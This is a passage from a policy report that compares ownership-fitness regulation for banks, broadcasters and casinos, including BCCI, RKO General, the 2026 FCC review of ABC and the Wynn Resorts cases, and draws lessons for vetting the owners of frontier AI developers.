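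A review can run past the limit because the clock doesn't start until the notice is complete. Most reviews are still fairly quick. In 2024, the Federal Reserve took 70 days on average to clear change-in-control notices for banks with under $1 billion in assets, and it cleared half of them in 58 days or less, according to its *Banking Applications Semiannual Report* (2025). The OCC may even clear a buyer before all the background checks have come back, then look for a legal remedy if they reveal a problem.

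Letting a purchase proceed unless the regulator objects suits small banks, whose owners may need to sell quickly and whose regulator can step in later. It would be a poor choice for a frontier AI developer, because once someone had copied a model, a regulator could not undo it. The risk of requiring explicit consent is that officials could block a purchase by never deciding.

The regulator can disapprove a purchase only on these grounds:

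- The purchase would create a monopoly or substantially reduce competition, without enough benefit to the community to outweigh the harm.
- The buyer's finances or the bank's prospects might endanger the bank or hurt its depositors.
- The competence, experience or integrity of the buyer or the proposed managers makes their control contrary to the interests of depositors or the public.
- The buyer has not supplied all the required information.
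- The purchase would harm the federal deposit insurance fund.

The OCC's list of concerns for the integrity test includes court judgments, indictments, consent orders and formal investigations that involve fraud, dishonesty, organised crime or breaches of banking or securities law, provided the case ended in an agreement or order. The OCC is also wary of anyone who ran or controlled a bank that went into receivership, or who has so much debt that he might press his new bank for money. The buyer then has to show that the past conduct has stopped or no longer matters. If the OCC disapproves the purchase, he has 10 days to request a hearing before an administrative judge, and can later go to court.

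### How a holding company application differs

A company that would become a bank holding company instead applies to the Federal Reserve for approval under the Bank Holding Company Act. The Federal Reserve again looks at finances, management and competition, but it must also consider the needs of the communities the bank serves and the stability of the US financial system.

The two routes differ more after the purchase. The Federal Reserve supervises a holding company for as long as it controls the bank. When an individual buys a bank, the regulator keeps supervising the bank but does not routinely reassess its owner, although it has separate powers against insiders who misbehave. For a year after the purchase, a national bank must report any change of chief executive or director to the OCC. The OCC can also attach enforceable conditions when it clears a buyer, but it does so infrequently.

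### Why so few buyers fail

The Federal Reserve almost never refuses anyone. Its published totals combine change-in-control notices with mergers, new branches and other applications, so they do not give a failure rate for bank buyers alone. The yearly figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Semiannual Report on Banking Applications Activity* (2018), the 2021 edition of the same report, the 2025 report and, for the latest year, the Federal Reserve's *Bank Applications and M&A*. Together they cover 12,259 applications from 2014 to 2025:

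| Outcome | Applications, 2014–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 11,353 | 92.6% |
| Withdrawn | 694 | 5.7% |
| No longer needed | 119 | 1.0% |
| Returned as materially deficient | 89 | 0.7% |
| Denied | 4 | 0.03% |

Many of the withdrawals were effectively refusals. Federal Reserve staff may tell an applicant that they cannot recommend approval, and the applicant can then withdraw before the Fed decides. Under its manual, the FDIC may offer a buyer the chance to withdraw even later in the process, after its lawyers have agreed that it should object.

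The Federal Reserve has sometimes reported how often this happens. In the second half of 2014, applicants withdrew 52 proposals, 17 of them after staff had said that approval was unlikely, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Details Approvals, Withdrawals of Applications* (2015). In the first half of 2016, 22 of 42 withdrawals followed such a warning, according to the journal's report of the same name (2016). If the lower of these rates, about a third, held for all 694 withdrawals, about 230 of them followed a staff warning, compared with four formal denials. This is a rough guess from two half-years, and some of those applicants may have fixed the problem and applied again.

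A quiet withdrawal spares the applicant a public finding that he is unfit and spares the regulator a hearing. But outsiders cannot see what standard the regulator applied, and the next regulator may not learn that the applicant failed. The figures also leave out unsuitable people who never applied because they expected to fail. If an AI regulator wants people to be able to judge whether its vetting works, it should publish the reasons for withdrawals, perhaps without names.

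### Buying without notice

A buyer who skips the notice still has to file it late and go through the same review. The OCC says he should not vote the shares until it has cleared him. He may have to sell the shares, and regulators can also fine him or seek a court injunction. The OCC may publicise any action it takes. If the FDIC expects to object to a late notice, it tells the buyer to submit a plan for giving up control, and in serious cases it can demand an immediate sale.

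### Promises from index funds

Index funds pose a different problem. A fund that tracks a stock index buys shares in every company in the index, so a manager such as Vanguard or BlackRock can end up owning more than 10 percent of a listed bank because savers keep giving it money. It would then have to file a notice for each such bank. Regulators have instead accepted written commitments to remain passive investors.

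Under the OCC's standard terms for these promises, the investor may have no more than one representative on the board, must limit its contacts with management to what is customary, and may not pledge the shares for a loan from a financial institution. It may vote just under 10 percent of the bank's shares as it likes, but must vote any others in the same proportion as the other shareholders. If it owns 14 percent and the other shareholders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, roughly 4 of its 14 percentage points must split 60 to 40 as well. The investor also agrees that any breach will count as deliberately exercising control.

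In a resolution from the FDIC (2024), FDIC director Jonathan McKernan noted that several fund groups had proposed to hold up to 24.9 percent of a class of shares in some banks' parent companies, with a board seat, and still not count as controllers. The FDIC had not required its own notices where the Federal Reserve had accepted a passivity commitment. McKernan thought regulators should reconsider how much assurance they had given the largest fund managers.

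Vanguard signed a new agreement with the FDIC on 27 December 2024. It added provisions for monitoring Vanguard's conduct and covered more banks than the 2019 version, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Signs Updated 'Passivity Agreement' to Limit Its Influence on Banks* (2024). BlackRock resisted, arguing that its agreement with the Federal Reserve was enough, according to Fortune's *BlackRock and Vanguard own huge amounts of bank shares* (2025). The FDIC twice extended BlackRock's deadline, to 10 February 2025. Talks continued without a new deadline after two directors who had pushed for closer scrutiny left the FDIC's board, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock hopes to end dispute with FDIC over bank stakes*.

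Federal policy has since moved towards lighter treatment. In March 2025, the FDIC withdrew a proposed rule on change-in-control notices (FDIC, 2025). The Federal Reserve plans to ease insider-lending limits for fund groups that stay passive, and it has extended the comment period to 4 November 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The question of how to treat index funds will probably also arise for AI developers once they join the main stock indexes. Passivity commitments would be a sensible approach, as long as somebody checks that the funds keep them.

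### BCCI and First American

All of this vetting depends on the regulator knowing who the buyer is. In 1981 the Federal Reserve asked who was behind the purchase of a Washington banking group, received a false answer, and took almost ten years to discover that it was false.

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. He ran it largely from London but incorporated its main parts in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no single regulator supervised the whole. Abedi wanted a bank in the United States.

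In 1977 and 1978, several wealthy Middle Eastern clients of BCCI bought shares in Financial General Bankshares, a holding company based in Washington. Each stayed just below 5 percent, the level at which a shareholder must disclose his stake. The federal securities regulator sued in 1978, alleging that they and BCCI were an undisclosed group. The defendants settled without admitting the allegation, and the investors then tried to buy the whole company.

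They did so through a new company, which had to apply to the Federal Reserve under the Bank Holding Company Act. After the lawsuit, officials wanted to know whether BCCI was behind the purchase. At a hearing in April 1981, the investors and their lawyers, led by the former defence secretary Clark Clifford, assured them that BCCI would neither own the shares nor finance the purchase. The Federal Reserve approved the application that August. The investors completed the takeover in 1982 and renamed the company First American, with Clifford as its chairman.

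The investors were nominees, people who hold shares in their own names for someone else. BCCI had lent them the money to buy the shares and taken the shares as security. It had privately agreed that they would not have to repay the loans with their own money, and it held papers that let it transfer or sell the shares. So BCCI bore the risk and had the power of an owner. A background check could not reveal this, because the men on the application really were rich and prominent, and the proof was in BCCI's files abroad.

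According to *The BCCI Affair* (1992), a Senate report by John Kerry and Hank Brown, the CIA told the Treasury and the OCC in 1985 that BCCI secretly owned First American. Neither agency supervised First American. The Federal Reserve did, but the CIA did not tell it. The Federal Reserve obtained solid evidence of the loans only in late 1990, opened a formal investigation in January 1991 and ordered BCCI to give up its shares that March. In July, regulators in several countries shut BCCI down over a much wider fraud. Clifford and his law partner Robert Altman said that BCCI had deceived them too. A New York jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and prosecutors dropped the case against Clifford because of his poor health.

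Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Foreign banks now need the Federal Reserve's approval to open US branches, and the Fed considers whether a regulator in the bank's home country supervises the entire group. The law also requires a foreign bank with US operations to report any lending secured by 25 percent or more of a class of a US bank's voting shares. BCCI would presumably have lied in that report too, so supervision of the whole group is the more important change. An AI regulator would have no such supervisor to consult. If a state secretly used its investment fund to finance a respectable buyer, an intelligence agency would probably have the evidence, as one did in 1985, and the regulator would need a right to receive it.

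### The British test

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain applies the same test to individuals and companies. Anyone who wants 10 percent or more of a bank's shares or votes, or a smaller stake that gives significant influence over its management, needs prior approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which consults the Financial Conduct Authority. The regulator considers the buyer's reputation and financial soundness, and the reputation and experience of whoever will run the bank. It also considers whether the bank will still be able to meet its regulatory requirements, whether the new group's structure would allow effective supervision, and whether there are grounds to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The check on structure addresses the weakness that BCCI exploited. It allows the regulator to refuse a buyer who has done nothing wrong if nobody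 could properly supervise the group behind him.

The British regulator has 60 working days from a complete application to decide, and can pause that period once to request information. If it doesn't decide in time, the law treats the purchase as approved. Buying without approval is a criminal offence. A buyer must also get approval again before their stake in a bank reaches 20, 30 or 50 percent. In the United States, a person who has cleared one review can often increase their stake without another, though crossing 25 percent generally requires a new notice and the OCC usually asks for one from a minority owner who gains a majority. The British thresholds would suit AI developers better, because these companies raise capital so often that an investor who looked harmless at 10 percent could hold 30 percent a few funding rounds later.

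## Can a broadcaster lose its licence because of its owner's character?

A bank regulator studies a buyer's integrity once and may never formally reassess it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US radio and television stations, can look again every eight years, when a station must apply to renew its licence. Broadcasters have lost licences because of their owners' conduct, but rarely, and the best-known case lasted more than twenty years. The power can also be abused. In November 2026, a federal judge found that the FCC had probably used an early renewal review to punish the television network ABC for what it broadcast.

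### Where the power comes from

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the FCC consider an owner's character on three occasions. Applicants for a new licence must show that they meet the FCC's requirements for citizenship, character, finances and technical ability. Anyone buying a station, or a company that controls one, must meet the same requirements and get the FCC's consent first. The FCC may not reject a qualified buyer because it would prefer another. A transfer that leaves the same person in control gets a much shorter review. A separate section of the Act limits foreign ownership.

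The third occasion is renewal. An FCC notice (2026) sets out the standard, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1996. The FCC must renew a station's licence if, during the licence term, the station served the public interest, the licensee committed no serious violations of the Act or the FCC's rules, and any lesser violations did not form a pattern of abuse. If the station fails to meet this standard, the FCC can still renew the licence for a shorter term or with conditions. It can refuse renewal only after a hearing, and only if no mitigating factors justify a milder penalty.

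The same notice bases these powers on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies. Two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, so the government has to choose who gets each one, and the courts have let the government expect something in return. This argument doesn't apply to AI developers, because training one model doesn't stop anyone else from training another.

### What counts as bad character

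"Character" could mean almost anything, and for decades the FCC considered a wide range of conduct. It narrowed the test in a 1986 policy statement and widened it somewhat in 1990. The two statements together cover:

- violations of the Communications Act or the FCC's own rules
- false statements to the FCC, and lack of candour, which means concealing or evading something with intent to deceive
- felony convictions of any kind (in 1986, the FCC had counted only crimes that involved dishonesty)
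- findings by a court or another agency that the owner defrauded the government or broke competition law in the media business.

The FCC generally ignores allegations of misconduct outside its field until a court or another agency has ruled on them, though it made an exception for conduct so shocking that almost everyone would condemn it. It usually disregards anything more than ten years old. It also considers how serious and deliberate the misconduct was, whether senior people took part, and what the company did to correct it. A parent company's misconduct counts mainly if the parent is closely involved in running the stations or shares key people with them.

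Some owners have lost their stations under the felony rule. In the 1990s, a Missouri court convicted Michael Rice, who owned several radio stations, of sexually abusing children. The FCC revoked his companies' licences in 1998, partly for the crimes and partly because the companies had misled it about his continuing role at the stations. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2000.

The candour test is the most promising item on this list for AI developers because it needs no prior record. A regulator could remove an owner who had deliberately misled it about his backers or plans, but it would first have to discover the deception, which was the difficulty with BCCI.

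### How a hearing works

Viewers, competitors or campaign groups usually challenge a licence renewal by filing a petition to deny with the FCC. If the petition raises a substantial question of fact, or if the FCC can't otherwise find that renewal would serve the public interest, the FCC issues a hearing designation order listing the questions to resolve. An administrative law judge takes evidence and writes an initial decision. The losing side can appeal to the FCC's commissioners and then to a federal appeals court. The station may keep broadcasting throughout.

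The burden of proof depends on the type of case. An applicant for a licence or a renewal generally has to prove that it qualifies, although the FCC may assign the burden differently on questions raised in a petition. If the FCC wants to revoke a licence before it expires, it has to prove its case. An agency that can demand an early renewal application can therefore put the burden on the broadcaster in the middle of a licence term.

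A hearing order alone can end a company's attempt to buy a broadcaster. In July 2018, the FCC sent Sinclair's $3.9 billion purchase of Tribune Media to a hearing, largely over whether Sinclair had been candid about who would actually control some stations it planned to sell. Tribune withdrew from the deal three weeks later, before any judge had heard evidence. Sinclair kept its existing licences and paid a $48 million penalty in 2020 to settle the FCC's investigations.

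### RKO General

RKO General, a subsidiary of the tyre manufacturer General Tire and Rubber, owned 4 television and 12 radio stations. In 1965 it applied to renew its licence for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles, and a local group called Fidelity Television applied for the same channel. At the time, the law allowed rivals to compete for a licence whenever it came up for renewal. Other groups later challenged RKO's stations in Boston and New York.

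Fidelity argued that it would run a better station. It also accused General Tire of pressing suppliers to advertise on RKO's stations if they wanted to keep General Tire's business. A hearing examiner favoured Fidelity in 1969. The commissioners overruled him in 1973 and renewed RKO's licence, on condition that RKO also won the Boston case.

In 1975, one of the challengers in the Boston case alleged that General Tire had bribed foreign officials and kept a secret fund for political contributions in the United States. RKO denied the allegations in its filings and did not promptly tell the FCC that the federal securities regulator was investigating its parent. General Tire settled with the securities regulator, and in 1977 published a report confirming much of what the challenger had alleged.

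In 1980, the FCC ruled by four votes to three that RKO was unfit to keep its television licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. It cited General Tire's misconduct, the pressure on suppliers, RKO's false financial reports to the FCC, and RKO's lack of candour during the case. The decision also put RKO's 13 other licences in doubt.

RKO appealed. In December 1981 a federal appeals court upheld the loss of the Boston licence, but only because RKO had been evasive with the FCC in that case. The court declined to rely on the other grounds. It sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC to decide what RKO's evasions in Boston meant for those stations. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and RKO left the air in Boston in May 1982.

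Congress then let RKO keep its New York station. A 1982 law required the FCC to renew the licence of any commercial station on the main television band that moved to a state without one. New Jersey had none, so RKO moved WOR-TV's official home to Secaucus and received a new five-year licence.

While the other cases continued, RKO admitted that its radio network had overcharged advertisers, partly by billing them for commercials that stations had not carried. In August 1987 an administrative law judge, Edward Kuhlmann, found RKO unfit to hold any of its 14 remaining licences and described its dishonesty as unmatched in the FCC's past cases. RKO's parent, by then called GenCorp, appealed to the commissioners, who encouraged it to sell the stations instead of waiting for a ruling.

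| Stations | Challenged from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| KHJ-TV, Los Angeles | 1965 | Sold to Disney in 1988 for about $324 million, of which Fidelity received roughly a third |
| WNAC-TV, Boston | 1969 | Licence lost in 1982; the new licensee paid about $22 million for the equipment and other assets |
| WOR-TV, New York | 1972 | Licence renewed in 1983 after the move to New Jersey; sold to MCA in 1987 for $387 million |
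| WHBQ-TV, Memphis, and 12 radio stations | 1980s | Sold by the early 1990s |

### A working sanction or an unusable one?

RKO probably lost over $100 million in Boston. In 1982 the media company Metromedia bought another television station there for $220 million, ten times what RKO got for its Boston assets, though the gap overstates the loss because that station was more successful than RKO's. RKO also gave Fidelity more than $100 million of the proceeds from the Los Angeles sale, and it eventually left broadcasting altogether. Other owners could see that the FCC punished evasive answers, because that was the one ground that survived the appeal.

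The process did almost nothing, though, to protect the public from a bad owner. RKO ran the Los Angeles station for 23 years after Fidelity's challenge, and it overcharged advertisers while the FCC was deciding whether it was honest enough to broadcast. It sold its New York station for a very good price. The FCC normally forbids an owner whose fitness is in doubt to sell before the case is over, so that the owner can't escape with the money. It made an exception for RKO, which suggests that the commissioners wanted to end the case more than they wanted to set a precedent.

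A similar case would be harder to bring today. In 1996, when Congress adopted the current renewal standard, it also barred rivals from applying for a licence until the FCC has refused to renew it. That removed the kind of challengers who had kept the RKO case going at their own expense because they hoped to win the stations.

An AI developer would go through many generations of models in 23 years, and even two years would be far too long if the owner could keep directing the company in the meantime. A fitness test for existing owners would need a way to suspend an owner's powers during the hearing. Suspension would let the test take effect sooner, but it would also make the test more dangerous, because an official could then take away an owner's control just by making an accusation.

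### The order against ABC

Critics of vague fitness standards got their best example on 28 April 2026, when the FCC's Media Bureau ordered Disney-owned ABC to apply within 30 days to renew the licences of all eight television stations it owns. This was 2.5 to 5.2 years before the licences would expire, according to the complaint ABC (2026) later filed in court.

FCC rules allow the agency to call in a licence for early renewal if it considers this essential to an investigation. The agency had hardly used this power in more than half a century, but it used it against a smaller company, Bridge News, the day before the ABC order. ABC's *Opposition to Petitions to Deny Renewals of Licenses* (2026) quotes a law firm's observation that many people thought the FCC had timed the Bridge News order so that ABC could not call its own order unprecedented.

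The FCC said that it was investigating whether Disney had discriminated by race or sex in hiring, promotion and pay. In a letter to a member of Congress defending the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) wrote that he had asked for the investigation in March 2025, that the FCC had sent Disney two rounds of questions, and that Disney's answers had been deficient. He stressed that the allegations were not findings and that the FCC was reserving judgement. A month earlier, however, he had told journalists that Disney had "created racially segregated spaces", according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC’s Carr Says ABC License Review Tied to Discrimination* (2026).

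The investigation was real and began long before the order. But Carr's letter undermines his claim that the FCC needed to call in the licences. To show that companies must answer the FCC's questions, he listed past penalties for not answering, which ranged from about $20,000 to a proposed $300,000. The FCC could have sought a similar penalty from Disney and kept demanding the documents.

ABC pointed to a different cause. President Donald Trump had been calling for the network to lose its licences since 2024, when he objected to how its journalists moderated a presidential debate. On 27 April he demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about Melania Trump, and the order came the next day.

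The FCC's character policy offered ABC some protection in theory, because the agency usually waits for a court or another agency to rule on misconduct outside its own field. But discrimination also breaks the FCC's own employment rules, and the FCC can investigate those breaches itself. ABC argued that the allegations still could not justify further proceedings unless a court or the federal employment regulator had found discrimination. WABC-TV, ABC's New York station, complained that the FCC's standard for when diversity programmes break its rules was "announced nowhere, defined nowhere, and exists nowhere".

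TechFreedom (2026), a libertarian-leaning think tank, made the same objection to the whole public interest test, which it called hopelessly vague. The group argued that if the FCC can't fine a broadcaster under a rule that doesn't clearly forbid its conduct, it certainly can't take away the broadcaster's licence under an even vaguer one. In a filing from Protect Democracy (2026), former FCC chairs and commissioners called the review unprecedented and accused the agency of trying to censor ABC and intimidate other broadcasters.

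Carr replied that Congress wrote the public interest standard and that the FCC has a duty to apply it. He also complained that Democrats had abused the same powers. He said the FCC under President Joe Biden had blocked the sale of a Spanish-language radio station for political reasons, held up hundreds of routine renewals, and considered a petition against the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia over what had appeared on a Fox cable channel. This is a partisan's account, but if it is even partly right, it supports the objection to vague standards, because officials of both parties have used them against broadcasters they dislike.

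### The injunction of November 2026

ABC and Disney sued in August 2026, arguing that the review was retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. To win such a claim, a plaintiff generally has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the government did it because of the speech.

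The FCC responded that the lawsuit had been filed in the wrong court and at the wrong time. It argued that Congress allows only the federal appeals courts to review its orders, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal* reported that the FCC also said an injunction would "hobble" its discrimination inquiry. While the case was pending, the FCC agreed to give at least 48 hours' notice before sending any of the licences to a hearing, according to NewscastStudio's *FCC asks judge to dismiss Disney lawsuit over ABC license reviews* (2026).

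On 25 November, Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington refused to dismiss the case and barred the FCC from continuing the early renewals. She found that ABC would probably show that retaliation had at least partly motivated the review, according to TheWrap's *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*.

Much of the judge's evidence came from officials' public statements. According to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses*, she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". After an earlier Kimmel joke in September 2025, Carr had warned on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way". The judge did not believe it was a coincidence that the order was issued the day after Trump attacked Kimmel.

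According to Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr’s War On ABC* (2026), the FCC conceded that it had other ways to order a hearing, and the judge thought its use of the harshest one suggested that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext.

The FCC had argued that the case was premature because it had not refused to renew any licence. The judge disagreed, because the threat was already changing what ABC broadcast. In July, ABC had streamed a presidential address that it said it would not otherwise have streamed. It had put Kimmel's interview with a Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and its talk show *The View* had stopped inviting candidates. The judge also rejected the argument that a company as rich as Disney would not be intimidated.

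The ruling is a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit continues, though the headline of NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) treats the question as settled. According to *Federal Judge Temporarily Halts FCC Move* (Mohan, 2026), the judge declined to forbid the FCC from threatening ABC in other ways because ABC had not said precisely what those might be. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* notes that the FCC's other investigations of Disney can also go on.

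The FCC called the decision wrong on the facts and the law. Carr said on 28 November that the agency could appeal and would win in the long run, and that it was "moving on dozens of different fronts" against broadcasters, according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*. The FCC had apparently not filed an appeal by 1 December. If a higher court accepts the FCC's argument about jurisdiction, the next broadcaster in ABC's position may have to complete the entire renewal process before any judge considers whether the process is retaliation.

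### What restrained the FCC

Most of the protection came from the First Amendment, which would protect the owners of AI developers less reliably. An owner who lost his position after criticising the president could bring the same claim as ABC, but one whom officials wanted to replace with a friend of the government might have no protected speech on which to base a claim.

ABC also benefited because Trump and Carr had repeatedly announced their motive, which allowed the judge to infer it. Officials who kept quiet about their motive and cited a plausible investigation would have been much harder to stop, particularly under a national security law that lets the government keep its reasons secret.

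The requirement for a hearing also stopped the FCC from simply cancelling the licences, and ABC's stations could stay on the air while the case went on. But a slow process can be a punishment in itself. ABC says that the FCC cannot lawfully grant a renewal more than 30 days before a licence expires, so the stations might have had to wait until at least late 2028 for one. Even with a judge who acted quickly, seven months passed between the order and the injunction.

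The renewal standard is fairly specific, and it gave ABC a strong defence if the case reached a decision. But it could not stop the FCC from starting the review, because the rule on early renewals requires only that the FCC consider the application essential to an investigation. A law on AI developers would need to restrict the power to open a fitness review as carefully as the power to remove an owner. For example, it could require evidence of a specific breach and let the owner challenge the review in court as soon as it opens.

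A company waiting for permission to buy has less protection than one that already holds a licence. In 2025, Skydance needed the FCC's consent to take over Paramount, the owner of CBS. That July, Paramount paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over a CBS interview. Skydance then promised the FCC to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias and to have no diversity programmes, and the FCC approved the deal two days later. Neither company sued, presumably because a delay could have made the deal collapse. An AI developer that needed approval for each large investor would face the same pressure whenever it raised money.

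## How do casino regulators remove an owner who is already in place?

US states with casinos treat a gambling licence as a privilege they can take back, so a casino regulator can review an owner's fitness at any time, whereas the FCC normally reviews a broadcaster's owner only when a licence comes up for renewal. Casino law is therefore the closest existing model for a continuing fit-and-proper test of AI developers' owners. Its best-known case began in 2018, when a newspaper reported allegations of sexual misconduct against Steve Wynn, the founder of Wynn Resorts. He left the company eleven days later, though no regulator had ordered him to.

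### Who must prove their suitability

Two agencies share the work in Nevada. The Gaming Control Board investigates people and files complaints. The Gaming Commission then decides whether they are suitable, meaning fit to be associated with a casino. Under *NRS 463.643* (2025) of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a shareholder's duties in a listed casino company depend mainly on the size of the stake:

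- Anyone with more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares must notify the commission after reporting the stake to the federal securities regulator.
- Anyone with more than 10 percent must apply for a finding of suitability.
- Anyone with a smaller stake, even a single share, must apply if the commission asks. It needs a reason to believe that the person's ownership conflicts with state policy.

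The commission can vet the company's bondholders on the same ground. Directors, officers and key employees who take an active part in the gambling business may also need to be found suitable.

Massachusetts sets its main threshold for shareholders at 5 percent. Applicants there must prove their fitness by clear and convincing evidence, which is stricter than the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

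In Nevada, too, the applicant bears the burden of proof, under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 16* (2026). The burden stays with the licensee after approval. In a complaint against another company, the Nevada Gaming Control Board noted that licensees must be able to prove at all times that they still qualify.

The suitability standard is very broad. According to the Nevada Appeal, suitability can depend on a background check or on any conduct that harms public "morals" or "good order" or discredits the state. In an AI law, such a vague standard would carry the same risk of retaliation as the FCC's standard.

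*Regulation 16* lets the commission consider a buyer's business record, integrity, lenders and plans for the company, and whether he has disclosed everything relevant. The applicant pays for the investigation. In Nevada he deposits the expected cost in advance and covers any excess, and Massachusetts charges an initial $400,000 for a casino application. An AI regulator could charge applicants in the same way, which would let it investigate a billionaire's finances thoroughly without asking the legislature for more money, but the bill could deter small investors.

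Britain's gambling regulator looks especially closely at where investors' money comes from. According to the Gambling Commission's *Change of corporate control*, the regulator usually wants evidence of the source of funds if a private individual puts in £50,000 or more. It may also ask fund managers for a list of the people they are investing for. Such questions might have exposed BCCI's nominees. But a buyer can take control of a British gambling company before seeking approval. The company then has five weeks either to apply to keep its licence or to surrender it.

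### Investors who stay passive

Banks, insurers, pension funds and registered fund managers can ask the Nevada Gaming Commission to waive the suitability requirement if they hold the shares purely as an investment. The waiver generally covers stakes of up to 25 percent, according to a guide from the law firm Womble Bond Dickinson. The commission's *Disposition July 2023 Agenda* (2023) records a waiver that let Fidelity's fund companies hold up to 25 percent of the listed casino companies it regulates. *A Practical Guide to Nevada Gaming Law for Institutional Investors*, from about 2009, noted that the commission had never refused a waiver. Massachusetts can grant similar waivers for stakes of up to 15 percent.

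A shareholder who decides to seek a change in a listed casino company's management, policies or charter must tell the Control Board within two days, then apply for a finding of suitability within another 30. The rule applies however few shares they own, so it covers an investor who stops at 4.9 percent to stay below a fixed threshold. Pension plans with under 10 percent are generally exempt. Intent is hard to prove, however, and a similar rule for AI developers would treat a shareholder who wanted more safety testing the same as one who wanted less.

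Nevada also regulates hostile takeovers. A bidder needs the commission's approval before taking control, and the commission tries to decide within 60 days. The state statute *NRS 463.623* (2022) also requires the commission to have rules for reviewing the tactics managers use to resist a takeover. For example, a company may need approval to buy out an unwelcome new shareholder at well above the market price. Once AI developers are publicly listed, a similar rule would give a regulator a say in takeover fights that directors and shareholders would otherwise settle among themselves.

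### Forcing a shareholder to sell

A shareholder whom the commission finds unsuitable must give up his shares by a date it sets, and keeping them any longer is a crime. Meanwhile, the company may not pay him dividends or let him vote. It must also try to make him give up his shares, if necessary by buying them.

A company normally has no right to take a shareholder's stock, so casino companies write that right into their charters. The charter of Wynn Resorts allowed it to redeem, or compulsorily buy back, the shares of anyone whom a regulator had found unsuitable or whom the board itself considered likely to endanger the company's licences. The board could decide what the shares were worth and pay with a ten-year promissory note at 2 percent interest.

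In 2012 the board used this clause against the company's largest shareholder. Kazuo Okada, a Japanese manufacturer of gambling machines, had helped finance the company from the start, and his firm Aruze USA owned almost 20 percent of it. He and Steve Wynn then fell out. Okada opposed the company's $135 million donation to the University of Macau and sued in January 2012 to see its financial records. He was also developing his own casino in Manila.

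The board had hired Louis Freeh, a former FBI director, to investigate Okada. Freeh reported that Okada and his associates had given Philippine gambling officials and their families about $110,000 in gifts and hospitality. Okada denied wrongdoing. On 18 February 2012 the board declared him unsuitable and cancelled Aruze's 24.5 million shares. In return Aruze received a $1.94 billion promissory note, about 30 percent less than the shares' market value. Nevada had found Okada suitable years earlier, and no gaming regulator had reversed that finding.

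The board may have had good grounds, since a casino company can lose its licence over a major shareholder's bribery. But the man it was judging was suing the company and had quarrelled with its founder, and finding against him saved the company about $800 million. In March 2018 Wynn Resorts agreed to pay $2.4 billion to end the litigation. Two weeks later Steve Wynn sold some of his own stock at $180 a share, a price at which Aruze's shares would have been worth about $4.4 billion.

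An AI developer could adopt a redemption clause without any new law. The clause would be useful if, say, a foreign government turned out to be behind one of the investors. But the founder's allies on the board could also use it to expel a shareholder who asked awkward questions. To reduce that risk, the clause could require a finding by an outside body before any redemption, and an independent valuation of the shares.

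### The allegations against Steve Wynn

On 26 January 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that several women had accused Steve Wynn of assaulting or harassing them. He denied it, but resigned as chairman and chief executive of Wynn Resorts on 6 February and sold all his shares in March for about $2.1 billion. Nevada began investigating after the Journal's report, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Massachusetts, where the company was building a $2.6 billion casino near Boston, opened its own investigation.

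Both states had already approved Wynn. In a 2022 filing by his lawyers, Campbell & Williams, he said Nevada had found him suitable in about 2005. He also admitted that he learned of a salon employee's allegations against him that year and of a cocktail server's in 2006. He settled with both women using his own money, but generally denied the regulators' allegations.

One of the settlements, for $7.5 million, was with a woman who had said that Wynn forced her to have sex, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Resorts fined $35M in Massachusetts*. Wynn and other executives did not disclose the payment to the Massachusetts regulator, which had investigated and approved him in 2013.

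Nevada dealt with the company first. On 28 January 2019 the Control Board announced both a ten-count complaint and a settlement. Wynn Resorts acknowledged that executives had mishandled complaints about its founder, but it did not admit some of the claims about what particular executives knew. The board in turn did not seek to revoke or restrict the company's licence. On 26 February the commission fined the company $20 million, according to The Nevada Independent's *Gaming Commission assesses Wynn Resorts a record-setting $20 million fine* (2019). The previous record fine was $5.5 million.

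The Massachusetts Gaming Commission held a three-day hearing on Wynn Resorts in April 2019 and announced its decision on the 30th. According to *MGC Issues Decision and Order Regarding Suitability of Wynn Resorts*, the company had repeatedly failed to investigate allegations properly or report them to the regulator. The commissioners blamed the culture of a "founder-led organization" that had treated its chief executive differently from everyone else. They still found the company suitable, but fined it $35 million and required it to pay for an independent monitor and to keep the jobs of chair and chief executive separate for at least the licence's 15-year term.

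Matthew Maddox, who had succeeded Wynn as chief executive, also kept his approval, though only by a majority vote. The commission fined him $500,000, partly because he had clearly failed to require an investigation of a spa employee's complaint. It also ordered the board to hire him an executive coach.

WGBH (2019) calculated that the $35 million fine was slightly less than two days of the company's revenue. The Nevada fine adds about one more day. Losing the licence would have cost the company far more, but it would also have hurt thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong and left Massachusetts with an almost finished casino and no operator. A regulator would face a similar problem with a frontier AI developer if the only serious penalty available were closing the company. The power to remove one person and leave the business running is more credible, because the regulator can use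 it without doing unacceptable damage.

### Could Nevada punish someone who had left?

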